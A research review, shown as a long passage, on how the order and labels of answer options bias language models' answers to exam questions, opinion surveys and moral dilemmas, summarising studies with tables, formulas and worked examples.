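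Zheng and colleagues changed the labels in two ways to separate label bias from position bias. In one version, they shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter then appears in every position, so a bias towards the first position cannot favour any particular letter. In the other, they removed the labels and had the model give the text of its chosen option, which removes label bias but leaves position bias.

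They measured bias by calculating, for each label, how often the model was right when the correct answer had that label. An unbiased model should do about equally well for all four labels, so the standard deviation of the four percentages shows how biased it is. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions:

| Labels | Bias, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | Bias, ARC |
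|---|---|---|---|
| In the usual order | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 |
| Shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 |
| Removed | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 |

Shuffling the labels hardly changed GPT-3.5's bias, but removing them eliminated most of it, so the model was mainly favouring certain letters. Removing the labels also reduced the average bias across the study's 20 models by 6.4 points on MMLU.

The result did not hold for every model. On MMLU, removing the labels increased the bias of Llama-2-13B from 7.5 to 9.6 and that of Llama-2-70B from 4.1 to 4.9. Zheng and colleagues suggest that label pull and position pull had partly cancelled each other out. For all models except GPT-3.5, removing the labels also meant that the researchers had to read the answer by comparing the probabilities of the full option texts, so the change in bias may not be due to the prompt alone.

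Other research found a stronger effect of position. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt Architecture Induces Methodological Artifacts in Large Language Models*, varied order and labels independently in five experiments in which GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 judged how similar things were. Both order and labels affected the models' judgments. In its summary of the study, Columbia Business School emphasises that the models favoured the first option whatever its label. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studied models that write multiple-choice questions, and found that the models put the correct answer first more often when the options had no labels. Labels can apparently hide an effect of position as well as add their own effect.

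Newer models are less sensitive to where the correct answer is. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test of always putting the correct answer in the same place. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst places was 15.3 points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Telling the models to think step by step reduced the gap to 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4 but did not change it for GPT-5.2. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with this instruction.

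These results come from questions with correct answers, which a capable model can work out, so it is less likely to rely on an option's position or label. An opinion question may have several defensible answers, so high accuracy on exams does not guarantee a small order effect on surveys.

### The arithmetic

Let p₁ be the share choosing an option when it comes first, and p₂ the share choosing it when it comes last. Then

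order-balanced share = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

order effect = p₁ − p₂

If 60% choose an option when it comes first and 44% when it comes last, its order-balanced share is the average, 52%, and the order effect is the difference, 16 points. A positive effect means primacy. Holbrook and colleagues subtracted the other way round, so their positive values meant recency. With more than two options, the average should also include orders that put the option in the middle.

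The order effect combines position pull and label pull. To separate them, a researcher can use each label in each place. Suppose a survey asks whether a city should build a library or a park. These hypothetical numbers show the percentage choosing the library:

| | Library has label A | Library has label B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library comes first | 70 | 58 | 64 |
| Library comes last | 54 | 42 | 48 |
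| Average | 62 | 50 | 56 |

Moving the library from last place to first adds 64 − 48 = 16 points, and changing its label from B to A adds 62 − 50 = 12 points. Most studies use only two of the four prompts, because they always label the first option A and the second B. They would compare 70% with 42% and find an order effect of 28 points, which is the sum of the effects of position and label.

Suppose instead that the model favours label B by 12 points. The library would get 58% when it came first with label A and 54% when it came last with label B. The usual comparison would show an order effect of only 4 points, even though the position pull is still 16 points. A small order effect can therefore come from two large pulls in opposite directions, and it may grow if the researcher changes the labels.

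In both cases, the average of the two usual prompts is 56%, the same as for all four. Reversing the options is enough to balance the result here because the two pulls add together. If label pull were stronger in first place than in last, the two averages could differ.

### Token probabilities and written answers

The size of the order effect also depends on how the researcher extracts the model's answer. First-token readout assumes that the most probable label matches the answer the model would write. But an instruction-tuned model may begin with "Sure" or decline to answer, in which case the probabilities of A, B and C describe a reply it would not have given.

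*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared models' first-token answers with their written answers on 414 opinion questions from OpinionQA, using six instruction-tuned models and ten orders of the options. The two answers differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% of the time for the largest. Refusals explained much of the difference, since the smallest model refused to answer about half of the questions, but the two methods often disagreed even when the model did answer.

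First-token readout was also very sensitive to an example in the prompt. When the instructions included a dummy question with the answer "C", it gave C as the largest Llama 2 model's answer about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under an instruction without an example. The model's written answers were spread more evenly.

Five of the six models were more consistent across the ten orders in their written answers than with first-token readout. Wang and colleagues measured consistency by entropy, which is zero if the model gives the same answer every time. With the least restrictive instruction, the smallest Llama 2 model had an entropy of 1.19 with first-token readout and 0.41 in writing. Some of this consistency may come from repeated refusals. Mixtral, the exception, had an entropy of 0.52 with first-token readout and 0.68 in writing.

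Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, found a similar difference for simulated respondents. They compared eight ways of getting an answer from a model and changed the prompts by reversing the options and by adding or removing labels. They used Fleiss's kappa to measure how well the answers agreed across these versions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for agreement no better than chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 with first-token readout, 0.74 when the model had to write out one of the permitted answers, and 0.76 when it answered freely and then classified its own answer.

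An order effect measured with first-token readout may overstate the effect in written answers. Studies that use different methods are therefore not directly comparable, even if they ask the same questions.

### One model standing in for a population

In a human survey, a 60–40 split means that people disagreed. With first-token readout, a single model can produce the same split by giving one label a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. Treating these probabilities as a distribution of opinion assumes that a model's uncertainty between two answers corresponds to disagreement among people.

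Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, tested whether the probabilities are suitable for this. The study is about the order of questions, not options, and uses a regularity found in human surveys. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked after the same question about Al Gore. Gore's share was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. But the share who gave different answers about the two men was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%.

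The QQ equality states that this share stays the same:

q = P(answers differ | A then B) − P(answers differ | B then A) = 0

The name stands for "quantum question", because researchers first derived the equality from a model of judgement that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. The equality holds approximately in 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys. Kang proves that it also follows from simpler explanations, such as some people repeating their first answer, so satisfying it does not show that a model or a person thinks in a "quantum" way.

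Kang asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct 18 pairs of questions in both orders. The model failed the test on 13 pairs. More importantly, for 17 pairs it gave one answer a probability above 99% at most of the points where Kang measured it. This was still true of 7 of the 8 pairs tested when Kang asked the model to answer as a survey respondent. Swapping the labels A and B changed the result of the test for 4 of 13 pairs. On the Clinton and Gore questions, q was −0.56 with one assignment of labels and +0.92 with the other.

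Order sensitivity can be hard to detect when a model is nearly certain of its answer. Suppose that an option's odds double when it comes first and halve when it comes last. If the model is otherwise evenly divided, the option's probability is 67% in first place and 33% in last, an order effect of 33 percentage points. If the odds in its favour are otherwise 999 to 1, the probabilities are 99.95% and 99.80%, an effect of only 0.15 points, even though order changes the odds by the same factor in both cases.

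A small order effect in one test can wrongly suggest that a model's answers are stable. For one of Kang's question pairs, reversing the questions changed the model's two "yes" probabilities by a total of about one percentage point when it answered directly, but by a total of 100 points when it answered as a survey respondent.

Kang therefore recommends checking that the probabilities are spread out before treating them as survey results, and routinely swapping the labels. The experiment used one small model, so it does not show that larger models are equally certain. Sampling the same model repeatedly would not solve the problem, because it produces random variation rather than a population of different respondents. A set of personas is closer to a population, but any bias they all share would remain.

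### What carries over from satisficing theory

The predictions about difficulty and ability carry over best from people to language models. Li had three sizes of Llama 3.1 classify 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution, then rearranged the options or reversed the question. Between 5% and 25% of the answers changed, and the larger models changed theirs less often. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found that every model tested favoured the first answer, but that instruction-tuned models did so less than base models. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, correcting for the bias mostly changed answers the model had been unsure of. This resembles the finding that order affects people most when a question is hard for them, although the cause may be different.

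The amount of text a model writes before it answers is partly comparable to the effort a person puts into answering. In the study by Li and colleagues, thinking step by step made most newer models less sensitive to the position of the correct answer, and models built to reason at length were almost unaffected by it. Step-by-step thinking helped GPT-3.5 much less, reducing its bias on MMLU only from 5.5 to 4.5.

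Explanations of order effects based on motivation and fatigue do not carry over from people to language models. People satisfice more towards the end of a long interview, but a researcher can ask a model each question in a new conversation. Asking a model to be careful does not seem to help. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them without bias, its bias on MMLU rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1.

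A model that answers immediately cannot stop at the first acceptable option, because it processes the whole list before answering. A model that reasons in writing could in principle judge the first option good enough and ignore the rest. The results on exam questions show little sign of this, but those questions have only one correct answer, while an opinion question may have several acceptable ones.

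Satisficing theory has no equivalent of label pull, and it cannot predict the direction of position pull in a model. It predicts primacy when people read and recency when they listen, but a model resembles both a reader and a listener. Like a reader, it has the whole list available throughout, but like a listener, it processes the options in a fixed order and cannot reprocess the first in light of the last. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, likewise conclude that the distinction between reading and listening does not transfer directly to models. Researchers therefore have to measure which end of the list a model favours. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern even among models of different sizes trained on the same data.

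## How large the effect is when models answer opinion surveys

Several research teams have measured the order effect by giving models questions from real opinion surveys, reversing the options and comparing the answers. The results range from no change in the answers to models giving the opposite opinion.

### Opinions that reverse with the list

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave psychology surveys to text-davinci-003, an early GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI. One question asked for the respondent's political orientation on a scale from "strongly liberal" to "strongly conservative". The model chose the last option, "strongly conservative", in 99.6% of 1,030 runs. When the scale ran the other way, it chose "strongly liberal", again the last option, 99.3% of the time. Of the almost 7,000 people who had answered the same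 question for an earlier project, 38% were liberal, 39% moderate and 23% conservative.

A near-unanimous answer from a model is weak evidence of a stable preference until someone has reversed the options. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu found nine questions that a model answered the same way more than 99% of the time, and reversed the options for each. In six cases, at least 90% of the runs still gave the original answer. For example, the model almost always chose to travel to a distant shop for a discount, whichever option came first. The other three answers changed, including the one about political orientation. When asked how much praise a company chairman deserved for a helpful side effect of a decision, the model chose "a lot" 99% of the time in one order and "none" 96% of the time in the other. It always chose a 1% chance of kissing a film star over a 1% chance of winning $50 when the kiss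 came first, but only 54% of the time when the kiss came last.

After stating its politics, the model rated how relevant considerations such as fairness, authority and purity are to right and wrong. When it had called itself liberal, its ratings were slightly more like those of human liberals than when it had called itself conservative, but they were still closer to those of human conservatives than to those of human liberals. So the order of the options determined which political label the model gave itself, but its later answers changed much less.

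### Hundreds of questions, older models

Nine questions are too few to show what usually happens. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) used 271 opinion questions from Pew surveys, each with at least three options. They asked each question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times with the order reversed, then measured the average change in the share of responses choosing an option at the end of the scale. The paper gives no unit, but the figures are presumably percentage points, since some in the same table are too large to be counts out of 50.

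| Size of Llama 2 | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | +24.9 | −9.8 |
| 13 billion parameters | +45.8 | −9.3 |
| 70 billion parameters | +5.1 | −0.5 |

The chat models, which Meta had trained further on instructions and human preferences, changed much less than the base models of the same size. Among the other three models, which had also had further training, Solar (another version of the largest Llama 2) changed by −9.7 points, GPT-3.5 Turbo by −2.7 and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct by −11.1. The changes for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the largest chat model were not statistically significant. Base and chat models moved in opposite directions, but it is unclear which direction the plus and minus signs each represent.

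People are usually less affected by the form of a question when they are confident of their opinion. The two smaller base models showed the opposite pattern when the answer options were reversed, changing their answers most where they had seemed most certain. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and the size of the change was −0.85 for the 7-billion-parameter model and −0.78 for the 13-billion-parameter one. One possible explanation is that these models often gave the same letter whatever it stood for, which would make their answers look certain even though reversing the list would change every one of them. For the six models with further training, the correlation was between 0.07 and 0.37, which is weak but in the same direction as in people.

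Tjuatja and colleagues also added typing errors to the questions, of a kind that generally doesn't stop people from understanding them. Scrambling the letters inside words changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by 16 points and the largest chat model's by 15, far more than reversing the options did. A model with a small order effect may therefore still give unstable answers when the questions change in other ways.

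GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct matched the American public about equally well on the original questions, but changes to the questions affected the two models' answers quite differently. Validating a model against an existing poll, with the options in one order, therefore does not show how the model would answer with the options in another order.

Tjuatja and colleagues did not ask people the reversed questions, so they could compare only the direction of the effect, not its size, with earlier research on people. They also tried GPT-4 but could rarely get a valid answer from it, so all nine models are from an older generation.

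### What a 2,027% increase means

In a later experiment, *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine somewhat newer instruction-tuned models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. They asked each question 25 times in each of 12 versions, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. Most versions tested other changes, such as typing errors and paraphrases, so the comparison between the original and reversed order of answer options uses a sixth of the interviews (27,900).

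When the list of options was reversed, all nine models more often chose the option that had moved from first to last. The increase ranged from 5% to 2,027% and was largest for Llama-3.1-8B.

These are relative increases, so they can be large even when the change in percentage points is modest. An option that goes from 1% of the answers to 21% has increased by about 2,000%. By the same measure, the average recency effect in the Gallup experiments, from 48.9% to 51.1%, is an increase of 4.5%. In Krosnick and Alwin's experiment on the qualities of a child, "has good manners" went from 10.1% at the bottom of the list to 26.4% at the top, an increase of 161%. Seven of the nine models had a smaller increase. Choosing three values out of 13 is an unusually demanding task, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that people's answers can also have large relative increases.

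Reversing the list also moved "Don't know" from last to first, which complicates the comparison. For Llama-3.1-8B, "Don't know" and invalid answers made up 18.8% of responses with the original list and 1.7% with the reversed one. For Qwen2.5-7B, they fell from 40.0% to 8.1%. On questions about elections, about half of Llama-3.1-8B's responses were "Don't know" or invalid with the original list, and none were with the reversed one.

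Moving "Don't know" could have produced part of the measured increase in these two models, because some answers that had gone to "Don't know" may have moved to the option that was now last. This is still an effect of order, and it fits a pull towards the last place. But it means the figures for these models do not show how order affects the choice between two substantive opinions. For most of the other models, the share of missing answers hardly changed, so this explanation does not apply to them.

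Rupprecht and colleagues also counted the questions on which a model's answers had exactly the same distribution in both orders. The share was 69% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 68% for Mistral-7B, 50% for Llama-3.3-70B and zero for Llama-3.2-1B. Larger models were generally more stable, although Mistral-7B is small. Models whose answers vary from one attempt to the next would score low on this measure even if order had no effect, because they would seldom produce exactly the same distribution twice with the same prompt. For the two largest models, random typing errors in the question were about as disruptive as reversing the list, with the distribution unchanged on 68% of questions for Gemini and 52% for Llama-3.3-70B.

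### Simulated respondents

Rupprecht and colleagues did not use personas in any of their interviews. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) found little sign that personas made order less important for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, although a detailed description of a respondent might have given the model a reason to prefer one option. They gave it 193 questions from the World Values Survey and told it to answer as a member of one of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. To test for order effects, they flipped the scale for half of the answers.

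They then converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1, on which a higher number means an option nearer the end of the original list. The average answer was between 0.44 and 0.48 with the original order, depending on the group, and between 0.25 and 0.27 with the order reversed. Reversing the options lowered the average by about 0.20, or four fifths of a step on a five-point scale, which means the model's answers shifted towards the options that now came later.

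The differences between the groups were much smaller. Simulated liberals averaged 0.48 and simulated conservatives 0.44 in the original order, compared with 0.26 and 0.27 in the flipped one. Flipping the order thus changed these averages about five times as much as switching between simulated liberals and conservatives did. This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because liberals and conservatives can disagree strongly on individual questions in ways that cancel out in the average, while the order effect mostly pushed in one direction.

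Williams and colleagues also tested OpinionGPT, which consists of versions of the same small model, each trained on Reddit posts by members of one group. Its order effects ranged from 0.13 to 0.30. The researchers conclude that the effect probably comes from the underlying model, and suspect that the model's small size is one reason. Their instructions may also have contributed, because they included a sample question whose last option was numbered 4, followed by "4: Agree strongly" as an example answer. Wang and colleagues showed with their dummy question that an example answer can strongly influence a model's choice.

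*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) studies current models using three questions about how often people feel left out, isolated or short of companionship. The answers add up to a score from 3 to 9, with higher scores meaning more loneliness. In all four European countries studied, adults aged 18 to 34 were lonelier than those aged 65 or older. In France, the older group's average was 1.00 point lower.

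In a small side experiment, the researchers reversed the order of the answer options for simulated French respondents. The table shows the older group's average minus the younger group's, so a negative number matches the pattern among real people.

| Model | Standard order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | −0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.50 | −1.67 |

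The order of three answer options determined whether the old or the young people simulated by GPT-5.6 Terra seemed lonelier. An equal effect on both groups would have cancelled out when the researchers subtracted one average from the other, so the order seems to have affected the two groups differently. Such a difference is harder to notice and correct than a general preference for one end of the list.

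However, each average is based on only six answers, so a single simulated respondent who went from the lowest score to the highest would change it by a full point. Li, Rettinger and Beyer therefore treat the experiment as a diagnostic rather than an estimate of the effect's size. Changes in wording had similar consequences in their main experiment, which used 50 answers per group. GPT-5.6 Terra's older Swedes were 1.70 points less lonely than the younger ones with one introductory sentence, and 0.90 points lonelier with another that meant practically the same. Order was therefore one of several things that could reverse the model's age gap.

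### When the average hides the effect

Reversing the options sometimes seems to make no difference. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) had a model write a short argument for a given position on each of 112 propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax". A second copy of the model then read each argument and chose the position it expressed from five options. GPT-4o-mini recovered the original position 57.0% of the time when the options ran from agreement to disagreement and 58.4% when they ran the other way.

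The results for the individual positions show that order did matter:

| Original position | Recovered, agreement first | Recovered, disagreement first |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 93.3% | 83.0% |
| Agree | 10.8% | 5.3% |
| Neutral | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Disagree | 31.0% | 41.1% |
| Disagree strongly | 78.4% | 90.7% |
| Average | 57.0% | 58.4% |

The model recovered each of the four non-neutral positions more often when that position was near the top of the list. Reversing the list raised recovery of the two forms of disagreement and lowered recovery of the two forms of agreement by similar amounts, so the average barely changed. The order effect appeared even though the prompt included an instruction to avoid position biases.

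GPT-4o-mini was identifying a position in a text, which is easier to get right than stating an opinion of its own. But the same cancellation can occur in a survey. Any summary that treats both ends of a scale alike, such as the overall accuracy of a simulation, can stay the same while the share for each answer changes by ten points. The average was a fair measure of how well GPT-4o-mini preserved positions overall, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how many of the arguments strongly agreed.

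### Why the studies disagree about direction

Rupprecht et al. and Williams et al. found that models tended to favour the last options, while Liu et al. found that they tended to favour the first. Differences between the models probably explain part of this disagreement, but the direction can also vary between questions for a single model. In experiments by Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, text-davinci-003 favoured the last option on political orientation and praise, and the first option in the choice between a kiss and cash.

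The labels are another likely reason. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) found that both the order and the labelling of choices affect models' survey answers. In the prompts of Tjuatja and colleagues, the first option always has the letter A, so reversing the list also gives most options a new letter. The measured effect therefore combines the effects of position and label. Li, Rettinger and Beyer kept the same number attached to each answer when they reversed the list, so a preference for a particular number could not cause the change. The printed examples in Rupprecht and colleagues also keep each answer's number the same, although in their description of the method the numbers change.

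Suppose a model has a 5-point bias towards the last position and a 10-point bias towards the label A. If the first option is always labelled A, the model will favour the first option by 5 points. If each option keeps its label when the order changes, the model will favour the last option by 5 points on average. Two studies of the same model could therefore correctly report order effects in opposite directions.

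Smaller details of the prompt can also matter. In the examples given by Rupprecht and colleagues, the question names the options ("very important, rather important…") before the list repeats them. The researchers reversed the list but not the question, so "very important" still came first in the prompt even when it was last in the list.

For Tjuatja and colleagues, the direction is uncertain because the paper's own descriptions conflict. It defines the change as

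Δ = count(q′[d]) − count(q[a])

where q is the original question, q′ is the reversed one, and a and d are the first and last options. Reversing the list moves the original first option to the end. Taken literally, the formula therefore compares how often the model chose the same option in last place and in first place, and a positive number means recency. But the paper treats positive numbers as human-like, and says that the human pattern in written surveys is primacy. The appendix adds that the researchers converted the reversed answers back to the original order before analysing them. In that case, q′[d] would refer to a different option from q[a], and the formula would not measure an order effect in the usual sense.

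The study is therefore not reliable evidence that base models favour the first option or that chat models favour the last. The difference between the two kinds of model is better supported, since it appears at all three sizes, but it also depends on the formula measuring what it was meant to measure.

### How the effects compare with those in people

The table compares the main results with the closest human figures. The human figure for the 0-to-1 scale assumes that 2% of respondents move from one end to the other. Two percent is about the largest effect that Mackinnon and Wang found for any option on an agreement scale.

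| Source | Models | Change when the options are reversed | Closest human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tjuatja and colleagues | Base Llama 2 models | 5 to 46 points | 2 to 3 points |
| Tjuatja and colleagues | Six models with further training | 0.5 to 11 points | 2 to 3 points |
| Park, Schoenegger and Zhu | text-davinci-003 | 0 to almost 100 points | 2 to 3 points |
| Williams and colleagues | Phi-3-mini with personas | 0.17 to 0.23 on a 0-to-1 scale | 0.02 |
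| Rupprecht and colleagues | Nine instruction-tuned models | 5% to 2,027% more answers | 4.5% on average by telephone, up to 161% for a long list |

Some models, especially larger ones with further training, show order effects within the human range, but others are far outside it. The defenders are therefore right that people make the same kind of error, but the models' errors are often larger. People show particularly small effects on familiar rating scales, which many of the questions in these studies use. People can easily use a scale such as "major reason, minor reason, not a reason" in either direction, so a ten-point change on it is more surprising than the same change on a list of 13 values.

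Many people also have an opinion before they see the options and give the same answer in any order, so the total for a human sample can change only by the share of people who are undecided or inattentive. When one model produces all the answers, the same order effect can influence every one of them. This is how text-davinci-003 could go from almost entirely conservative to almost entirely liberal, which would be practically impossible for a sample of a thousand Americans.

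Most of the largest effects come from models that few researchers would choose today. The Llama 2 models and text-davinci-003 are several generations old, Phi-3-mini has fewer than four billion parameters, and seven of the nine models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested have eight billion or fewer. Shifts of 20 or 40 points may therefore not carry over to current leading models. Newer models show smaller order effects on exam questions, such as GPT-5.2's gap of 3.6 points in English, which is a reason to expect smaller effects on surveys too.

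But the result for GPT-5.6 Terra, though it rests on few answers, is a reason not to take this for granted. It comes from a current model, a familiar three-point scale and a question on which real people show a clear pattern. A researcher simulating a survey with a model of this generation cannot infer the size or direction of its order effect from older models. They would need to ask the actual survey questions in both orders and collect enough answers to compare each group separately.

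## How far current models' moral judgements depend on the form of the question

Someone who approves of a decision should answer yes to "Do you approve?" and no to "Do you oppose?". In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) put moral dilemmas to language models in such opposite phrasings. The models too often gave the same answer to both. According to Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, this inconsistency was far greater than people's sensitivity to framing and persisted when the researchers repeated the questions.

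Anyone who asks only one of the two questions will get a clear answer and not notice the problem. Even the two answers together don't show what went wrong. A model that says "no" twice may be rejecting whatever the question proposes, favouring the word "no", or choosing the option that comes last in the prompt. Only the third is a response-order effect. Huang designed an experiment to distinguish these causes.

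### Separating order from wording

Huang used 20 dilemmas about subjects such as assisted dying, ransom payments and overloaded lifeboats, nearly all taken word for word from the materials of Cheung and colleagues. In each dilemma, one action breaks a moral rule or harms someone for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered in 23 configurations, each a combination of a model and a reasoning setting. They gave about 1.35 million answers, mostly in July and August 2026, each in a new conversation. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about vets, so the main results cover the other 18.

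In the first test, the question used either "approve" or "oppose", and the prompt offered either "yes or no" or "no or yes". For each order, Huang's measure of inconsistency amounts to

d = P(yes | approve) + P(yes | oppose) − 1

A consistent model scores 0, because it says yes to exactly one of the two questions. A model that always says yes scores +1, and one that always says no scores −1. Write d₁ for the score when "yes" comes first and d₂ for the score when "no" comes first. Then

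word effect = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

position effect = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

The position effect is the usual order effect, so a value of −0.21 means 21 percentage points of recency.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the most extreme d₁ in the study, −0.91. When "yes" came first, it said yes to fewer than 5% of the questions, although a consistent model would say yes to half. Its word effect was −0.70 and its position effect was −0.21, which implies that d₂ was −0.49 and that the model said yes about 25% of the time when "no" came first. Order affected its answers, but the pull towards "no" was more than three times as strong. These figures are less precise than they appear, because only 43% of the planned sets of yes/no answers from this model were complete and readable.

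The word effect still combines a bias towards the word "yes" with a bias towards agreeing. To separate these, Huang had the models answer with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. The second test varied the verb, the letter that meant yes, and the order of the two answers, giving eight versions. Across all eight, any preference for a letter or position cancels out. If a model still gives the affirmative answer more than half the time, it has what Huang calls verdict attachment, a preference for the affirmative whatever its label or position.

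GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had the largest verdict attachment, +0.42, which means 71% of its answers were affirmative. Combined with its average stance, this implies it approved of the greater-good course about 57% of the time and opposed the same course about 85% of the time.

### A measure of stance without yes or no

Huang also needed to know what each model thought of a dilemma apart from any yes/no question. The models therefore rated how acceptable each of the two courses was. The rating questions varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), which end of it was the favourable one, and whether the question asked what was acceptable, what was right or what one should do. With two courses to rate, this makes 24 questions per dilemma. After converting all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, Huang calculated

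θ = average rating of the greater-good course − average rating of the rule-following course

A model that rates the courses 0.7 and 0.4 has a θ of 0.3, a mild preference for the greater good.

The ratings also depended on the form of the question, but much less than the yes/no answers did. The typical spread in θ between equivalent rating questions was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, while θ varied across dilemmas by at least 1.35 on the 2-unit scale. The spread between equivalent questions came mostly from the wording and the direction of the scale, and hardly at all from using 100 points instead of 10.

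### Different models, different biases

The table shows five models with reasoning turned off. The last three columns come from the test with letters. A negative label pull means a bias towards B, and a negative position pull means a bias towards the answer listed last.

| Model | d₁ (yes/no test) | Verdict attachment | Label pull | Position pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | +0.04 | −0.40 | −0.08 |
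| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | +0.42 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.26 | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.22 | −0.08 | +0.07 |

The two models with the worst yes/no scores had almost no verdict attachment, while the three with good scores had a lot. Luna's word effect was only −0.03, so it would pass a yes/no test that balanced both the verb and the order. Huang concludes that the models that pass such a test can be exactly those whose largest bias it cannot detect.

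The practical risk is narrower than this suggests, because Luna's answers in the yes/no test were balanced on average. Either a tendency to avoid the word "yes" cancelled out its preference for the affirmative, or that preference appears mainly when other symbols stand for yes and no. In both cases, the danger is that someone tests the model in one format and then uses it in another. The preference appeared with all five pairs of labels that Huang tested in this way, at every reasoning setting, so it was not specific to the letters A and B.

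Luna's verdict attachment of +0.42 came from questions that Huang reversed by changing one word, "approve", to "oppose". When Huang instead rewrote the whole question so that "yes" favoured the other course of action, as Cheung and colleagues had done, the attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. A pull towards "no" also appeared in the yes/no test, where the word effect went from −0.03 to −0.29. For the two Claude models that Huang retested, d₁ became slightly more extreme, reaching −0.94 for Haiku 4.5 and −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5. The +0.42 is therefore a result for one model and one way of reversing the question, and researchers cannot subtract it from Luna's answers in general as a fixed correction.

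Huang gives three reasons to doubt that neutrality explains much of the models' tendency to answer "no" to both questions. Someone who neither approves nor opposes could reasonably answer that way, and yes/no answers alone cannot rule this explanation out. But the models nearly always chose a side when they could answer in their own words. The tendency towards "no" also largely disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced the words, although it was just as easy to be neutral about the questions. Finally, GPT-5.4 mini was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and Sonnet 4.5 on all 18, yet their word effects were −0.03 and −0.70.

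The direction of the order effect also changed with the format. In the yes/no test, the Gemini models favoured the answer listed first, while the Claude models that showed a sizeable effect favoured the one listed last. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning had a 13-point recency effect with "yes" and "no", practically no order effect with A and B or with 1 and 2, and a 13-point primacy effect when plus and minus signs stood for the answers. So it makes little sense to describe even a single model as having a general primacy or recency bias.

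### Why a small bias may not mean a stable judgement

Order and wording matter most when a model is torn between two answers. Huang describes this with a logistic curve, in which the probability of choosing the greater-good course is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here m is the strength of the pull, added in one version of the question and subtracted in the other. A larger s means the model moves more gradually from one answer to the other as its stance changes. If m is 0.2 and s is 0.3, the two versions differ by 32 points for a model with no preference (θ = 0), but by only 8 or 9 points for one with a strong preference (θ = 0.8).

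A near-zero average can therefore mean several things. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning seems to have little word bias, because it was close to undecided on 17 dilemmas and the wording still made almost no difference. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so its small average is weak evidence of how it would answer harder questions. Opus 5 with maximum reasoning switched so abruptly from one answer to the other that Huang could not estimate its susceptibility precisely.

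Huang tested the susceptibility curve by using it to predict how Haiku 4.5 would answer ten new dilemmas. The predicted word and position effects were −0.44 and −0.37, and the observed effects were −0.49 and −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, however, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and assuming the same position effect as before would have been more accurate. The curve explains why undecided models are more susceptible, but it cannot yet be used to correct individual answers.

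### What reasoning changes

Models do not always reason when asked to. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in more than 96% of their answers. Even with a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. The "reasoning on" and "reasoning off" conditions in a comparison can therefore be nearly identical.

When models did reason at length, the largest yes/no biases shrank. The d₁ score moved towards zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5. For Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the recency effect from 13 points to 2 but did not remove the pull towards a particular word. For Luna, more reasoning reduced verdict attachment from +0.42 to +0.22, while d₁ stayed between −0.07 and −0.09. The yes/no test alone would therefore have shown no improvement. For GPT-5.4 mini, d₁ rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at the low setting,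 then fell to +0.11 at the high one.

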